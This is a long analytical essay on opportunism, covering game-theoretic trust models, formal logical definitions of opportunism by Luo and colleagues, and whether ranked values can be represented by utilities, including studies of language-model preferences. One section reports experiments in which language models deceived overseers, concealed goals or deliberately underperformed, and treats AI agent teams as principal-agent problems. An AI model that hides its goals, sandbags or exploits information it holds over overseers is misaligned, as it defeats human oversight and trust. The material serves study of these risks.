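Williamson considers this view of opportunism too narrow, since a manager may work very hard at building an empire that doesn't benefit shareholders. He quotes the economist Oliver Hart, who argues that it may take an enormous bonus to make such a manager give up power, and that limiting the power directly can be cheaper.

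### Opportunists among other people

So far everyone has cheated when it paid. Courtois and Tazdaït instead assume a fixed share of good suppliers, who honour trust, and bad ones, who abuse it. A buyer meets a stranger once and cannot tell which kind it is. Trust pays if the share of good suppliers is greater than

```
loss if cheated / (loss if cheated + gain if honoured)
```

A buyer who pays 6 for a cup gains 4 if it is sound and loses 6 if it is broken, so buying is worthwhile on average only if the share of good suppliers exceeds 6/10. This is the same 60% as in the cup market, because the buyer faces the same gamble. Courtois and Tazdaït show that if buyers copy whatever has worked well, and the share is above the threshold, they all end up trusting strangers, because they gain on average even though bad suppliers still cheat them.

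They then add people who sometimes buy and sometimes sell, as on eBay. If good types are common enough, even the bad types among these people come to honour trust. This result depends heavily on the assumption that anyone who trusts as a buyer is also honest as a seller, but a real opportunist could trust when buying and cheat when selling.

Cabon-Dhersin and Ramani (2007), in *Opportunism, Trust and Cooperation*, study partnerships between people who meet only once, when some are opportunists, others are not, and nobody can tell which. They compare two standard games, which can be illustrated with these payoffs:

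| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 each | 2 each |
| Only one cooperates | −1 for the cooperator, 3 for the cheat | 1 for the cooperator, 3 for the cheat |
| Both cheat | 0 each | −1 each |

Suppose players can either join a partnership or stay out and get 0. Non-opportunists always cooperate once they join, while opportunists do whatever gives them the higher payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, opportunists always cheat, so a non-opportunist gets 2 with another non-opportunist and −1 with an opportunist. If g is the share of non-opportunists, a non-opportunist does at least as well by joining as by staying out when 2g − (1 − g) ≥ 0, or g ≥ 1/3. In chicken, a cooperator gets at least 1 whatever the partner does, so joining is better than staying out even in a population of opportunists. These results match the main contrast in *Opportunism, Trust and Cooperation*,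 where trust in the prisoner's dilemma depends on the chance of meeting a non-opportunist, while trust in chicken depends only on the payoffs.

In Chicken with these payoffs, an opportunist does better by cooperating if fewer than two thirds of partners cooperate, and better by cheating if more do. Adding non-opportunists therefore does not raise the total rate of cooperation until they exceed two thirds of the population, because the opportunists respond by cheating more often. If 40% of people are non-opportunists, the opportunists settle into cooperating about 44% of the time, which brings the total to two thirds. If 60% are non-opportunists, the opportunists cooperate only about 17% of the time, and the total is still two thirds.

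A companion paper, *Does trust matter for R&D cooperation?*, applies the approach to firms that do research together. It defines trust as each firm's belief that its partner will respect the contract. The more each firm's knowledge leaks to the other, the more trust they need before they cooperate.

These models take the mix of types as given. Adriani and Sonderegger (2013) ask how that mix could last if opportunists always earn more. They argue that people tend to assume others are like themselves. Trustworthy people therefore expect to meet honest partners and trade more, and the profits from trading can make up for what they lose by not cheating. Both types can then survive.

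In these models, opportunism is whatever the payoffs and available information make optimal, and there is no separate account of values. In Courtois and Tazdaït's model, a good supplier also maximizes a payoff, but the payoff for honouring trust includes a bonus for fairness that outweighs the gain from cheating. If a supplier earns 2 by honouring trust and 3 by cheating, any bonus above 1 is enough. An opportunist is a supplier without a large enough bonus. The bonus might stand for honesty, pride or fear of hell, and the model does not distinguish between them.

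This makes the models easy to use, because they can predict who will be cheated, and when, from payoffs, patience and information alone. But, as with bare preferences, nobody can tell without knowing the reason for the bonus how it would change in a new setting.

### Applications to AI agents

In 1985 Williamson gave robots as an example of perfect obedience, at least within their limited range. Rauba and colleagues think that description no longer fits software agents. They cite experiments in which language models deceived their overseers or secretly pursued their own goals, and they propose treating teams of AI agents as principals and agents. A typical team has a supervisor that divides a task among other agents and combines their answers. Each agent has read material that the supervisor has not, and the supervisor usually sees little of its reasoning. An agent that conceals its goals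 before it gets the job resembles the owner of a broken cup, and one that deliberately underperforms resembles the miner who shirks.

LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that getting an AI system to share human values is itself a principal-agent problem. The argument relies on a standard result that a principal with no information gap could write a contract that controlled the agent perfectly, even if their goals conflicted. LaCroix infers that the problem is mainly one of information, and that solving it will require language. The hold-up model is a reason for caution about the first inference, because in that model both sides know everything relevant and the deal still fails when nobody can enforce the price.

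*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists information asymmetries and commitment problems as separate risk factors when AI agents interact. It also points out that private information can cause even agents with the same goal to fail to coordinate, which opportunism cannot explain.

The remedies are harder to apply to AI than the diagnosis is. The formula that Rauba and colleagues borrow from economics adds a payment to whatever else the agent gets from an outcome. A $30 bonus works on the miner because the miner wants money. To design a bonus for a language model, someone would first have to know the model's goals, which is a problem if the model conceals them.

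## Opportunism as a condition defined in logic

In the economic models, the modeller decides which action counts as cheating and writes it into the payoffs. A logical definition instead makes opportunism a condition that a program can check, given what each party knows and values and what an action changes. Jieting Luo developed several such definitions between 2015 and 2020 with John-Jules Meyer, Frank Dignum and Max Knobbout, mostly at Utrecht University. The definitions differ because they serve different purposes. For example, a monitoring program that cannot observe intentions needs a definition that does not mention them.

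### The first definition

The series began with *Towards A Formal Model of Opportunism Based on Situation Calculus* (Luo, Dignum and Meyer, 2015). The situation calculus is a logical language for describing how actions change the world. In it, do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. A situation is a history of actions, so selling the cracked cup silently and selling it after mentioning the crack lead to different situations, even though in both the buyer ends up with the cup and the seller with the money.

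Luo's thesis contains a revised version of the definition, which in words is:

```
KnowAsym(i, j, φ, s)     i knows φ in situation s, j does not know φ,
                         and i knows that j does not know φ

ValueOpp(i, j, s, s′)    s′ is better than s for i and worse than s for j

Opportunism(i, j, a, s)  =  KnowAsym(i, j, φ, s)
                            and i intends to promote its own value by doing a
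                            and φ

where φ is ValueOpp(i, j, s, do(a, s))
```

The sentence φ, "the action helps i and hurts j", appears twice. It has to be true, and i has to know it while j does not.

To compare two situations, each agent checks whether one particular sentence is true in each. The seller might use "I have ten euros", which the sale makes true, and the buyer "I hold no cracked cup", which the sale makes false. The two agents must use different sentences, because the same sentence cannot go both from false to true and from true to false. In the 2015 version, agents instead gave each situation a number, so both parties could judge the sale by the same value, such as economic value, as long as the seller's number rose and the buyer's fell.

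Luo's definition makes knowledge asymmetry the precondition of the action. In the situation calculus, a precondition normally states when an action is possible. Repairing something, for instance, requires a broken object and some glue. The asymmetry makes more sense as a precondition for the sale to be opportunistic, because the literal reading would make it impossible to sell the cup to a buyer who knew about the crack.

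### What the buyer does not know

The asymmetry in the definition is about who gains and who loses, not about the crack. Luo defends this with a case in which both parties know about the crack and the seller asks a high price. The buyer does not know that a cracked cup is worth much less, so the seller can still take advantage of them. A buyer who wants an ornament, however, may not know about the crack and still lose nothing by the sale. Ignorance of the crack is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for opportunism.

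The buyer still has to be ignorant of some fact. Agents in these models know every logical consequence of what they know, so a buyer who knew about the crack, the worth of cracked cups and their own values would also know about the loss. In Luo's case, the buyer doesn't know what the cup is worth.

Strictly, the condition requires only that the buyer not know both that the seller gains and that the buyer loses. A buyer who foresees the loss but does not know that the seller gains also meets it, which is probably not what Luo intended.

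### Foreseeing a loss without intending it

An opportunist in this model knows that the other party will lose but need not intend the loss. The business researchers T. K. Das and Noushi Rahman define opportunism between partner firms as the pursuit of gains by deceit at a partner's expense. Luo and colleagues object that this definition suggests a wish to do harm, which is not part of Williamson's definition. Their example is a free rider, who uses a public good without paying. The free rider knows that other people will have to pay more or get less, but it would be odd to call that the aim.

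The 2015 paper models intention in the same way as knowledge. An agent intends whatever is true in every situation that fits its intentions, so it also intends everything that follows logically from what it intends. The thesis avoids this by listing the sets of situations that the agent intends, so an agent may intend a set without intending a larger set that contains it. Luo illustrates the need for this with a patient who goes to the dentist to have a tooth fixed and expects pain but does not intend it.

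In the cup example, the seller gains money whether or not the cup is cracked, but the sale hurts the buyer only if it is cracked. The seller's gain and the buyer's loss therefore occur in different sets of situations, and the seller can intend one without the other.

This separation fails when one party's gain is logically equivalent to the other's loss. Suppose exactly one of us must have a certain coin, and each of us values having it. The situations in which I gain the coin by taking it are exactly those in which you lose it, so the thesis cannot represent me as intending my gain but not your loss. Luo claims only that opportunists *need not* intend the loss, which still holds in general, although they must intend it in cases like this one.

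### Several actions in a row

Luo extends the definition to sequences of actions and to the rules of a whole system. Both extensions also appear in *A formal account of opportunism based on the situation calculus* (2017). For a sequence, the asymmetry must hold before every action, and the agent must perform each action intending to promote its own value. The values only have to be opposed across the sequence as a whole.

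Suppose the seller takes payment on Monday and hands over the cracked cup on Tuesday. On Monday the seller gains ten euros, and the buyer's value, "I hold no cracked cup", stays true. On Tuesday the buyer's value becomes false, and the seller gains nothing more. The two actions together promote the seller's value and violate the buyer's, but neither action does both on its own.

The example also shows a problem with the condition on intention. The seller already has ten euros by Tuesday, so handing over the cup cannot make "I have ten euros" become true. Read literally, the definition requires the seller to intend that handing over the cup will do this. Luo's reason for the condition is that intentions persist while people carry out a plan, so it would be enough for the seller to intend to profit from the plan as a whole.

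Luo adds a property called non-compensation, which means that at some point in the sequence the victim's value becomes false and nothing the opportunist does afterwards makes it true again. This property already follows from the opposition of values. The victim's value is true at the start and false at the end, so there must be a last action that turns it from true to false, after which it stays false. In the thesis, Luo instead argues from the opportunist's character, on the grounds that someone who harms others deliberately will not make up for it.

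Whether a sequence counts as opportunism therefore depends on where it ends. Suppose the seller sells the cracked cup on Monday and swaps it for a sound one on Wednesday. Monday's sale counts as opportunism by itself, but the sequence from Monday to Wednesday does not, because the buyer ends up without a cracked cup. Luo also infers that a loss that comes with the last action is permanent, but this does not follow, because a buyer who has just received a cracked cup may still be able to return it.

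### Harm in steps too small to count

A sequence can also do harm even if no single step seems to. Luo's example is again free riding. For illustration, a resident might skip a hundred payments of ten euros towards a shared bill, leaving a thousand neighbours to cover the difference. Each skipped payment costs each neighbour one cent, so all hundred cost each neighbour one euro. If the neighbours care about a euro but not about a cent, the sequence is opportunistic but none of its steps are. Luo compares this to the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does.

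The model can represent this because an agent may use different sentences to judge different pairs of situations. The neighbours judge a single skipped payment by a sentence that is always true, so they never register a loss, but they judge all hundred skipped payments together by a sentence about the total cost.

If they used the same sentence throughout, such as "this has cost me less than 50 cents", the fiftieth skipped payment would make it false. The later model also cannot represent a harmful sequence whose steps are all harmless to the victim. It gives every agent a fixed, ranked list of values, and preferences derived from such a list are total and transitive. If no step made a neighbour worse off, the final state would therefore be at least as good for them as the first.

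### Opportunism against a system

The other extension replaces the buyer with a whole system, such as a market with its rules. An action is forbidden if it happens in none of the ideal alternatives to the present situation. The system's value falls when somebody performs a forbidden action. An agent is opportunistic towards the system if it intends to promote its own value by a forbidden action, succeeds, and knows about this clash of values while the system does not. The agent therefore knows that the action is forbidden.

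If the market's rules allow sellers to stay silent about defects, selling the cracked cup may be opportunistic towards the buyer but not towards the market. Luo also suggests treating inaction as a kind of action, which would cover a seller who withholds information that the rules require them to disclose.

The thesis represents the system as a set of agents but does not explain what it means for such a set to know something. If the system knows whatever any member knows, opportunism against it is impossible, because the opportunist is a member. If the system knows only what every member knows, one uninformed bystander is enough to create the knowledge asymmetry, even if the market's inspectors have seen everything. The definition needs to specify whose knowledge matters, and the inspectors seem the natural choice.

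For monitoring, Luo uses a much simpler definition, in which an action is opportunistic if it breaks a norm and promotes the agent's own value. A norm here is a set of forbidden transitions, such as all sales of broken cups. The definition omits knowledge and intention because a monitor cannot observe them. Luo instead assumes that people break norms deliberately, as when they drive too fast. A seller who believes the cup is sound therefore also counts as an opportunist.

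### The version without intention

The 2019 version, which Luo, Meyer and Knobbout (2020) summarize in *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Opportunistic Propensity in Multi-agent Systems*, returns to two agents and a single action. It uses the strict rankings of values described earlier and drops the explicit condition on intention:

```
Opportunism(i, j, a)  =  KnowAsym(i, j, promoted(v*, a) ∧ demoted(w*, a))

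v*   the most important of i's values that action a changes
w*   the most important of j's values that action a changes
```

The definition consists entirely of knowledge asymmetry. It does not need a separate condition that i gains and j loses, because i knows that this will happen, and agents in the model can only know what is true. It also omits intention, because the model assumes that agents are rational and therefore always intend to promote their own values.

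The new version is slightly less precise. The actual state determines which value is v*, but the agent may not know which state is actual. Suppose the seller cares most about not being fined and next about money, and cannot tell whether an inspector is watching. In fact nobody is, so the most important change is that the seller gets money. The seller knows the sale will bring in money either way, which satisfies the new definition. But the seller does not know that the sale is an improvement overall, because with an inspector present it would also bring a fine. The thesis's first definition requires the agent to know that the new situation is better by its own values, so this sale would not count as opportunism.

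### When opportunism is likely

An agent has an "opportunistic propensity" if it has both the ability and the desire to be opportunistic. Ability means that the knowledge asymmetry exists. Desire means that the action is a rational alternative, so no other action the agent knows it can take is certain to turn out better. According to the theorem of Luo and colleagues, agent i is likely to do a to agent j as opportunistic behaviour if and only if three conditions hold:

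1. In every state that i cannot rule out, a promotes v* and demotes w*. In at least one state that j cannot rule out, it does not do both.
2. The result of a is better than the present state for i and worse for j.
3. No other action that i knows it can take dominates a.

"Likely" does not refer to a probability here. It means only that a rational agent might choose the action.

The sale of the cracked cup meets all three conditions if the seller cares only about having ten euros and the buyer only about not having a cracked cup. The seller knows the cup is cracked, so in the only state the seller considers possible, the sale promotes the seller's value and demotes the buyer's. The buyer also considers it possible that the cup is sound, in which case the sale would not demote the buyer's value. Keeping the cup would leave the seller without the money, so it does not dominate the sale.

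Small changes to the case alter the result:

| Change | Is the silent sale opportunistic? | Might a rational seller choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes |
| The seller ranks honesty above money | no, because the most important change is a loss for the seller | no, keeping the cup is better |
| The seller ranks money first and honesty second, and could sell a sound cup for the same price | yes | no, selling the sound cup is better |
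| The buyer wants only a pretty cup, and this one is pretty | no, because the buyer does not lose | yes |

The condition that i gains and j loses is redundant because it follows from the condition on knowledge. The actual state is among those that i cannot rule out, so a promotes v* and demotes w* there. Since these are the most important changes for the two agents, a is better for i and worse for j.

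The theorem has a more serious fault, which is that its conditions leave out part of the definition. Knowledge asymmetry also requires i to know that j is unaware, and none of the three conditions ensures this. Suppose the buyer handled the cup while the seller was busy, as in the earlier example. Three states are possible:

```
State 1 (actual)   cracked, and the buyer has not noticed
State 2            cracked, and the buyer has noticed
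State 3            sound

In state 1, the seller cannot rule out states 1 and 2.
In state 1, the buyer cannot rule out states 1 and 3.
In state 2, the buyer can rule out everything but state 2.
```

The sale helps the seller and hurts the buyer in states 1 and 2, so the seller knows that it will do both. It does not hurt the buyer in state 3, so the buyer does not know about the loss. Selling is also better for the seller than keeping the cup, so all three of the theorem's conditions hold. But the seller cannot rule out state 2, in which the buyer knows about the loss, so there is no knowledge asymmetry and the sale is not opportunistic by the definition.

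The theorem's conditions are therefore necessary for opportunism but not sufficient. A repaired condition would require that, in every state i cannot rule out, j cannot rule out some state in which the action fails to help i or fails to hurt j. *Towards a Framework for Predicting Opportunism in Multi-agent Systems* (Luo, Meyer and Knobbout, 2017) avoided the problem by simply requiring knowledge asymmetry about the gain and the loss. The later version introduced the error when it spelled that condition out.

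### When opportunism is impossible

Predicting opportunism takes a lot of information. Showing that it cannot happen is often easier and removes the need to monitor for it. The model has three results of this kind.

Suppose the seller and the buyer have the same knowledge, meaning that they consider exactly the same states possible. If the seller knows that the sale will help the seller and hurt the buyer, this is true in all of those states, so the buyer knows it too and there is no asymmetry. The same proof works if the buyer knows more than the seller, because the buyer's possible states are then all among the seller's.

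Opportunism cannot occur between two agents with the same value system. Because they rank the same values in the same order, the most important value that an action changes is the same for both. Opportunism would require that value to be false before the action, so that the seller can gain it, and also true before the action, so that the buyer can lose it.

This result does not cover two people who each want only money for themselves. Their values are agent-relative, which makes them different formulas, so each person may well cheat the other.

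An action cannot be opportunistic if the two agents' value systems are compatible with respect to it. They are compatible unless the action promotes the most important value it changes for the first agent and demotes the most important value it changes for the second. For example, a seller who wants money and a buyer who wants a pretty cup have compatible value systems with respect to the sale. Opportunism requires the seller to know that the sale helps the seller and hurts the buyer, but the seller cannot know this because it is false.

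This last result nearly restates the definition, since compatibility just means that one of the definition's requirements is missing. It is still useful because a designer can check compatibility without finding out what anybody knows. Compatibility depends on the particular action, not just on the relationship. The same seller and buyer would be incompatible for the sale of an ugly cup if the buyer had ordered it unseen and it replaced a pretty one. Compatibility also depends on who is acting. A sale that hurts the seller and helps the buyer counts as compatible when the seller is the possible opportunist, even though their values are opposed.

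### Checking a whole system

A program can use the theorem to look for opportunism in a complete map of a system's states and actions. It goes through the transitions one by one:

1. Find the most important value that the action changes for each of the two agents.
2. Check that the acting agent knows about its gain and the other's loss, and that the other agent does not.
3. Check that the new state is better for the acting agent and worse for the other.
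4. Compare the action's possible outcomes with those of every other action the agent knows it can take, to make sure that none dominates it.

If any transition passes every check, the system allows opportunism. The running time is at most of the order of n × m × k², where

- n is the number of transitions,
- m is the largest number of actions available in any state,
- k is the size of the largest group of states that an agent cannot tell apart.

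Most of the computation is in the last step. An action has up to k possible outcomes, and the program compares each of them with up to k outcomes of each of up to m other actions. That takes up to m × k² comparisons per transition, or n × m × k² for n transitions. With 1,000 transitions, 5 actions and groups of 20 states, this is 1,000 × 5 × 400, or two million comparisons, which is a small computation for a computer.

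Repairing the theorem does not raise this bound. For each of up to k states that the acting agent cannot rule out, the program has to check up to k states that the other agent could not rule out, which adds at most k² checks per transition. The comparison of outcomes can also be made faster. Since the agent can rank all the outcomes, one action dominates another exactly when its worst outcome is better than the other's best. For two actions with 20 outcomes each, the program can find the worst and the best by looking at 40 outcomes instead of comparing 400 pairs.

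The bound is less reassuring for large systems because it depends on the size of the map. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts produce more than a million states. An agent that does not know ten of those facts may be unable to distinguish 1,024 states, which makes k² about a million.

The calculation also requires information about which agents are involved in each transition and how they rank their values. Designers usually cannot inspect the agents' internal workings, so Luo and colleagues have them consider several possible value systems and assume the worst case. With five values, each agent could have any of 120 strict rankings, which gives 14,400 combinations for two agents. The designer must check every combination that cannot be excluded.

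### One action and no reputation

The 2019 model covers one choice of one action. Agents do not act at the same time, so the seller alone performs "sell" and the buyer cannot refuse. The seller also does not consider what happens after the sale. A seller who deals honestly with regular customers and cheats tourists has the same values and the same immediate gain in both cases, so the model predicts the same behaviour towards both. Luo and colleagues leave reputation, warranties, contracts and norms to future work.

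Luo and colleagues also assume that all the agents know one another's value systems, on the ground that values are more stable and more alike than beliefs or desires. In the cup example, if the seller could not tell whether the buyer wanted something to drink from or an ornament, the seller would not know that the buyer would lose, so the sale would not be opportunistic by the definition, however sure the seller was about the crack. They accept that later work could relax the assumption.

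*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a related definition for AI agents that does not rely on ranked values. It describes "information asymmetry exploitation" as an agent's use of privileged information to benefit itself while making the outcome worse for other agents or for their common objective. The agent need not know that the others will lose, or that they lack the information. However, its behaviour must depend on the information, which Luo's definitions do not require. For example, a seller who hands over every cup without comment and at the same price, whether it is cracked or sound, is not acting on the knowledge of a crack, but selling the cracked cup can still be opportunistic by Luo's definitions.

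## Whether a ranking of values can be replaced by numbers

Luo models values as a ranking partly because, in Luo's view, not everything can be evaluated with numbers. Defenders of utility reply that numbers can describe anyone whose preferences are orderly. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual conditions. If an agent's preferences are total and transitive, there is a utility function that orders the outcomes exactly as the agent does.

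For a finite set of outcomes, these conditions are enough for a utility function to exist. Luo's rule, which goes by the most important value that changes, always meets them. So a strict ranking of finitely many true-or-false values always has a utility function, and finding one is easy.

### Doubling the weights

Give the least important value a weight of 1, the next a weight of 2, then 4, 8 and so on. The utility of a state is the sum of the weights of the values that hold in it. Take the agent from the earlier example, who ranks the rent above a tidy flat and a tidy flat above a free evening:

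| State | Rent (4) | Tidy flat (2) | Free evening (1) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the shift | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| After the cleaning | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The totals put the shift first, the cleaning second and the start last, as the ranking does. The orders match because each row can be read as a binary number, such as 100 for the shift and 011 for the cleaning, and the leftmost digit on which two binary numbers differ decides which is larger.

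To prove this for any number of values, take two states that differ, and let 2ᵏ be the weight of the most important value on which they differ. Every more important value adds the same amount to both totals. The state where the deciding value holds gains 2ᵏ from it. The other state can gain at most the sum of all the smaller weights:

```
1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹  =  2ᵏ − 1
```

Its total is therefore at least 1 lower, regardless of the lesser values. Two states that agree on every value have the same total, and the agent is indifferent between them.

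Weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 do not work. Suppose an action gains the most important of four values and loses the next two:

| Weights | Gain | Loss | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 3 + 2 | −1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 8 | 4 + 2 | +2 |

The action is the better choice under the ranking and the doubled weights, but the worse one under the other weights. When every combination of values is possible, a set of positive weights reproduces the ranking if and only if each value's weight is larger than the sum of the weights of all lower-ranked values.

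Luo's objection that weights merely discount other people's interests is a good one against weights taken from a value's position in the list, but it does not apply to weights that double with each step up the list. A seller who gives money a weight of 8 and three of the buyer's interests weights of 4, 2 and 1 will always choose the money, because 8 is more than the other three combined. Dividing these weights by their total gives an ordinary multi-attribute utility, with weights that add up to 1.

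Engineers already combine rankings with numbers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a learning agent by Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues that has strictly ranked values but pursues them through numerical rewards.

The numbers add no information, though. Weights of 1, 10 and 100 would represent the same ranking, so the 4:1 ratio between the scores of the shift and the start is meaningless. The weights are also awkward to handle. With twenty values, the top weight is 524,288, and inserting a new value in the middle of the list means doubling every weight above it. I don't expect a questionnaire to produce such weights, but people can put a few values in order without much trouble.

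### A ranking with no utility

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function can represent some total and transitive preferences. One example is a buyer who wants the strongest cup available and considers size only when choosing between equally strong cups, where strength and size can both vary continuously.

Suppose this buyer did have a utility. At each strength, a large cup would score higher than a small one, leaving a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different strengths could not overlap, because even a small cup of greater strength must score higher than a large cup of less strength. Each gap would contain a fraction, so each strength would have its own fraction. But one can arrange all the fractions in an endless list, and the mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include every point on a continuous scale. There are therefore more strengths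 than fractions, so the utility cannot exist.

The trouble comes from having a continuous quantity at the top. The same proof works if size comes in only two grades. If the yes-or-no value is on top instead, there is a utility. For a seller who would not lie for any sum of money, one example is

```
u  =  h + m / (1 + m)

h   1 if the seller is honest, 0 if not
m   euros received
```

Finite numbers can give honesty strict priority over money. For example, honesty with no money scores 1, while a lie that earns a million euros scores 0.999999.

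Debreu's result does not help Luo's case much, because any total and transitive preference over a countable set of options can be represented by a utility function. Luo's agents have finite lists of true-or-false values, and real prices come in whole cents, so the set of options is countable.

### Values that resist comparison

Incomparable values are a more serious problem. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that two options can fail to be equally good even when neither is better. A common example is the choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Someone who finds neither better may still find neither better after the law firm offers a slightly higher salary. This rules out a tie, as in the earlier example of red, white and blue, since the higher salary would have broken it. No single utility can represent this, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are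 equal.

Ruth Chang, another philosopher, agrees that the options are not equal but denies that they are incomparable. Mozart was plainly more creative than a hopeless sculptor, but that sculptor could improve in small steps until he was as good as Michelangelo. Chang argues that no small step could make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Since neither is better and they are not equal, Chang says they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The argument resembles the puzzle about removing grains from a heap, so the claim about small steps is less secure than it sounds. John Broome attributes such cases to vagueness in the word "better". Others say that one career is better but the chooser doesn't know which.

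Modellers can represent the gap with several sets of weights at once, counting one option as better only if it scores higher under all of them. Suppose the chooser's weight for money lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the rest goes to art:

| Career | Money | Art | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Lawyer with the raise | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
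| Clarinettist | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The raise improves the lawyer's career under both weights, but with or without the raise, that career does not beat the clarinet career under both. So numbers can represent incomparability, but a single number per option cannot, and neither can Luo's strict ranking. Raz's cases therefore support partial orders and count equally against a strict ranking and a single utility.

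### Choices that involve risk

When an agent has to gamble, the right choice can depend on the numbers as well as the ranking. The earlier customer prefers a winning lottery ticket to a sandwich and a sandwich to nothing. With doubled weights, the sandwich is worth 1 and a winning ticket 2, so a ticket that wins with probability p is worth 2p on average, and the customer should choose the ticket over the sandwich if p is above one half. With weights of 1 and 100, the customer should choose the ticket if p is above one in a hundred. Both sets of weights represent the same ranking, so the ranking gives no reason to prefer one threshold to the other.

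John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how an agent's choices between gambles can supply the sizes that a ranking lacks. If those choices meet a few conditions, the agent acts as if it were maximizing average utility, and the choices determine every utility once a zero point and a unit are set, as with a temperature scale. For example, if getting nothing has zero utility, a customer who is indifferent between a sandwich and a one-in-five chance of winning a prize values the prize five times as much as the sandwich.

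One of their conditions rules out strict priority. Suppose a cup seller ranks "nobody is hurt by my goods" above money and applies that ranking to gambles, so that any increase in the chance of injury outweighs any profit. The seller can then never sell a cup, because any cup might shatter in somebody's hand. No finite weight on injury reproduces this behaviour, because under any such weight a small enough risk is worth taking for a profit of ten euros. Hardly anyone behaves this way, since even people who say that safety comes first drive to work. Luo's own model avoids the absurd result that the seller can never sell anything only because it contains no probabilities.

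### Trade-offs that people refuse

When people choose among a few outcomes that are all certain, weights that double with each step up a strict ranking predict the same choices as the ranking itself, so those choices cannot show which form is better. An experimenter has to vary the amounts, the number of lesser values at stake, or the odds. If people protected their top value however much else they lost and however small the risk to it, that would favour a strict ranking. If they switched at a stable point, and weights estimated from some choices predicted others, that would favour graded weights. If a small improvement to one option left people as undecided as before, that would favour a partial order. Stable cycles, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, would count against all three.

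Some people seem to have values that they won't trade for anything else. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) reviews theories in which such values work as vetoes, including Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca's work on "protected values" and Philip Tetlock's on "taboo trade-offs", which people think it wrong even to consider.

Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, tested this with real money. They had 43 adults choose between 62 pairs of opposing statements, on subjects ranging from "You are a Pepsi drinker" to "You believe in God". The participants could then name a price between $1 and $100 for signing a document that reversed an answer, or refuse to sell it. On average they put 58.6% of their answers up for sale. Most responses were either the minimum price or a refusal. When 28 participants answered again 6 to 14 months later, they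 gave the same answer 96.4% of the time on the values they had refused to sell.

The offers were small, so refusals that look like strict priority may have another explanation. Berns and colleagues concede that participants might have refused only because the money was not enough. They also paid each participant the average over all items, sold or not, so a single sale could add at most $100/62, or about $1.61. Someone who turns that down might still accept a larger amount. Even refusing every offer, however large, would fit a utility function, as the formula for the honest seller shows.

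Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, found that people will compromise when lives are at stake. In one version of their dilemma, a country can end a war by conventional fighting, in which 6 million soldiers die, or by bombing that kills 4 million civilians and saves nearly all the soldiers. It can also mix the two, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians it kills. A strict ranking would mean no bombing if sparing civilians came first, or as much bombing as possible if the total number of survivors did. Many people chose a point in between.

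Across 21 scenarios with different numbers, their judgments also met a demanding test of consistency. Under this test, choosing one option when another is available counts as evidence that the person finds the chosen option at least as good, and no chain of such choices may lead to a contradiction. People who maximize a utility would be expected to pass. The result doesn't quite exclude a ranking of yes-or-no values, since ranking "at least half the civilians live" above "at least half the soldiers live" would also produce a compromise.

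*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. It used all 28 pairs of eight patients, who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking (rare or frequent) and health (no other major problems, or skin cancer in remission). The 289 people generally favoured the younger patient, but could favour the older one if the younger drank frequently and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the patient who drank less.

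Dickerson and colleagues conclude that people trade values off while these models behave almost lexicographically. The human result combines many people's choices, however, and a group can appear to make trade-offs that none of its members makes. Suppose 40% of people put age first, 30% put drinking first and 30% put health first, and everyone in the last two groups puts age second:

| The younger patient's disadvantage | Share choosing the younger patient |
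|---|---|
| Drinks more | 70% |
| Has had cancer | 70% |
| Both | 40% |

The majority seems to weigh two disadvantages against youth, even though every individual follows a strict ranking. Only each person's own choices can show whether that person makes trade-offs.

In a related experiment, Dickerson and colleagues let people and models flip a coin instead of choosing. People used the coin across most of the scenarios, and the models rarely did. This is some evidence of human indecision, but flipping a coin makes sense both when options are equally good and when they are incomparable. Improving one patient's case slightly and offering the coin again would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

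### Whether language models have a utility

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a utility function can describe the preferences of language models. They had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and presented each pair in both orders. They fitted a utility that gives each outcome an average value and a spread, to allow for inconsistent answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected from random choices. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of the gambles' outcomes, which does not follow from a ranking alone.

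The fitted utilities imply exchange rates. GPT-4o, for example, appeared willing to give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such a rate depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order, so it needs stronger evidence than showing that the preferences contain no cycles.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) looked for a ranking before any averaging. Five models were given pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and had to choose the worse of each pair. Each description involved a violation of one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. With five models, six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, this made 60 sets of 21 choices.

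| Test | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of several rankings | 13 of 60 |

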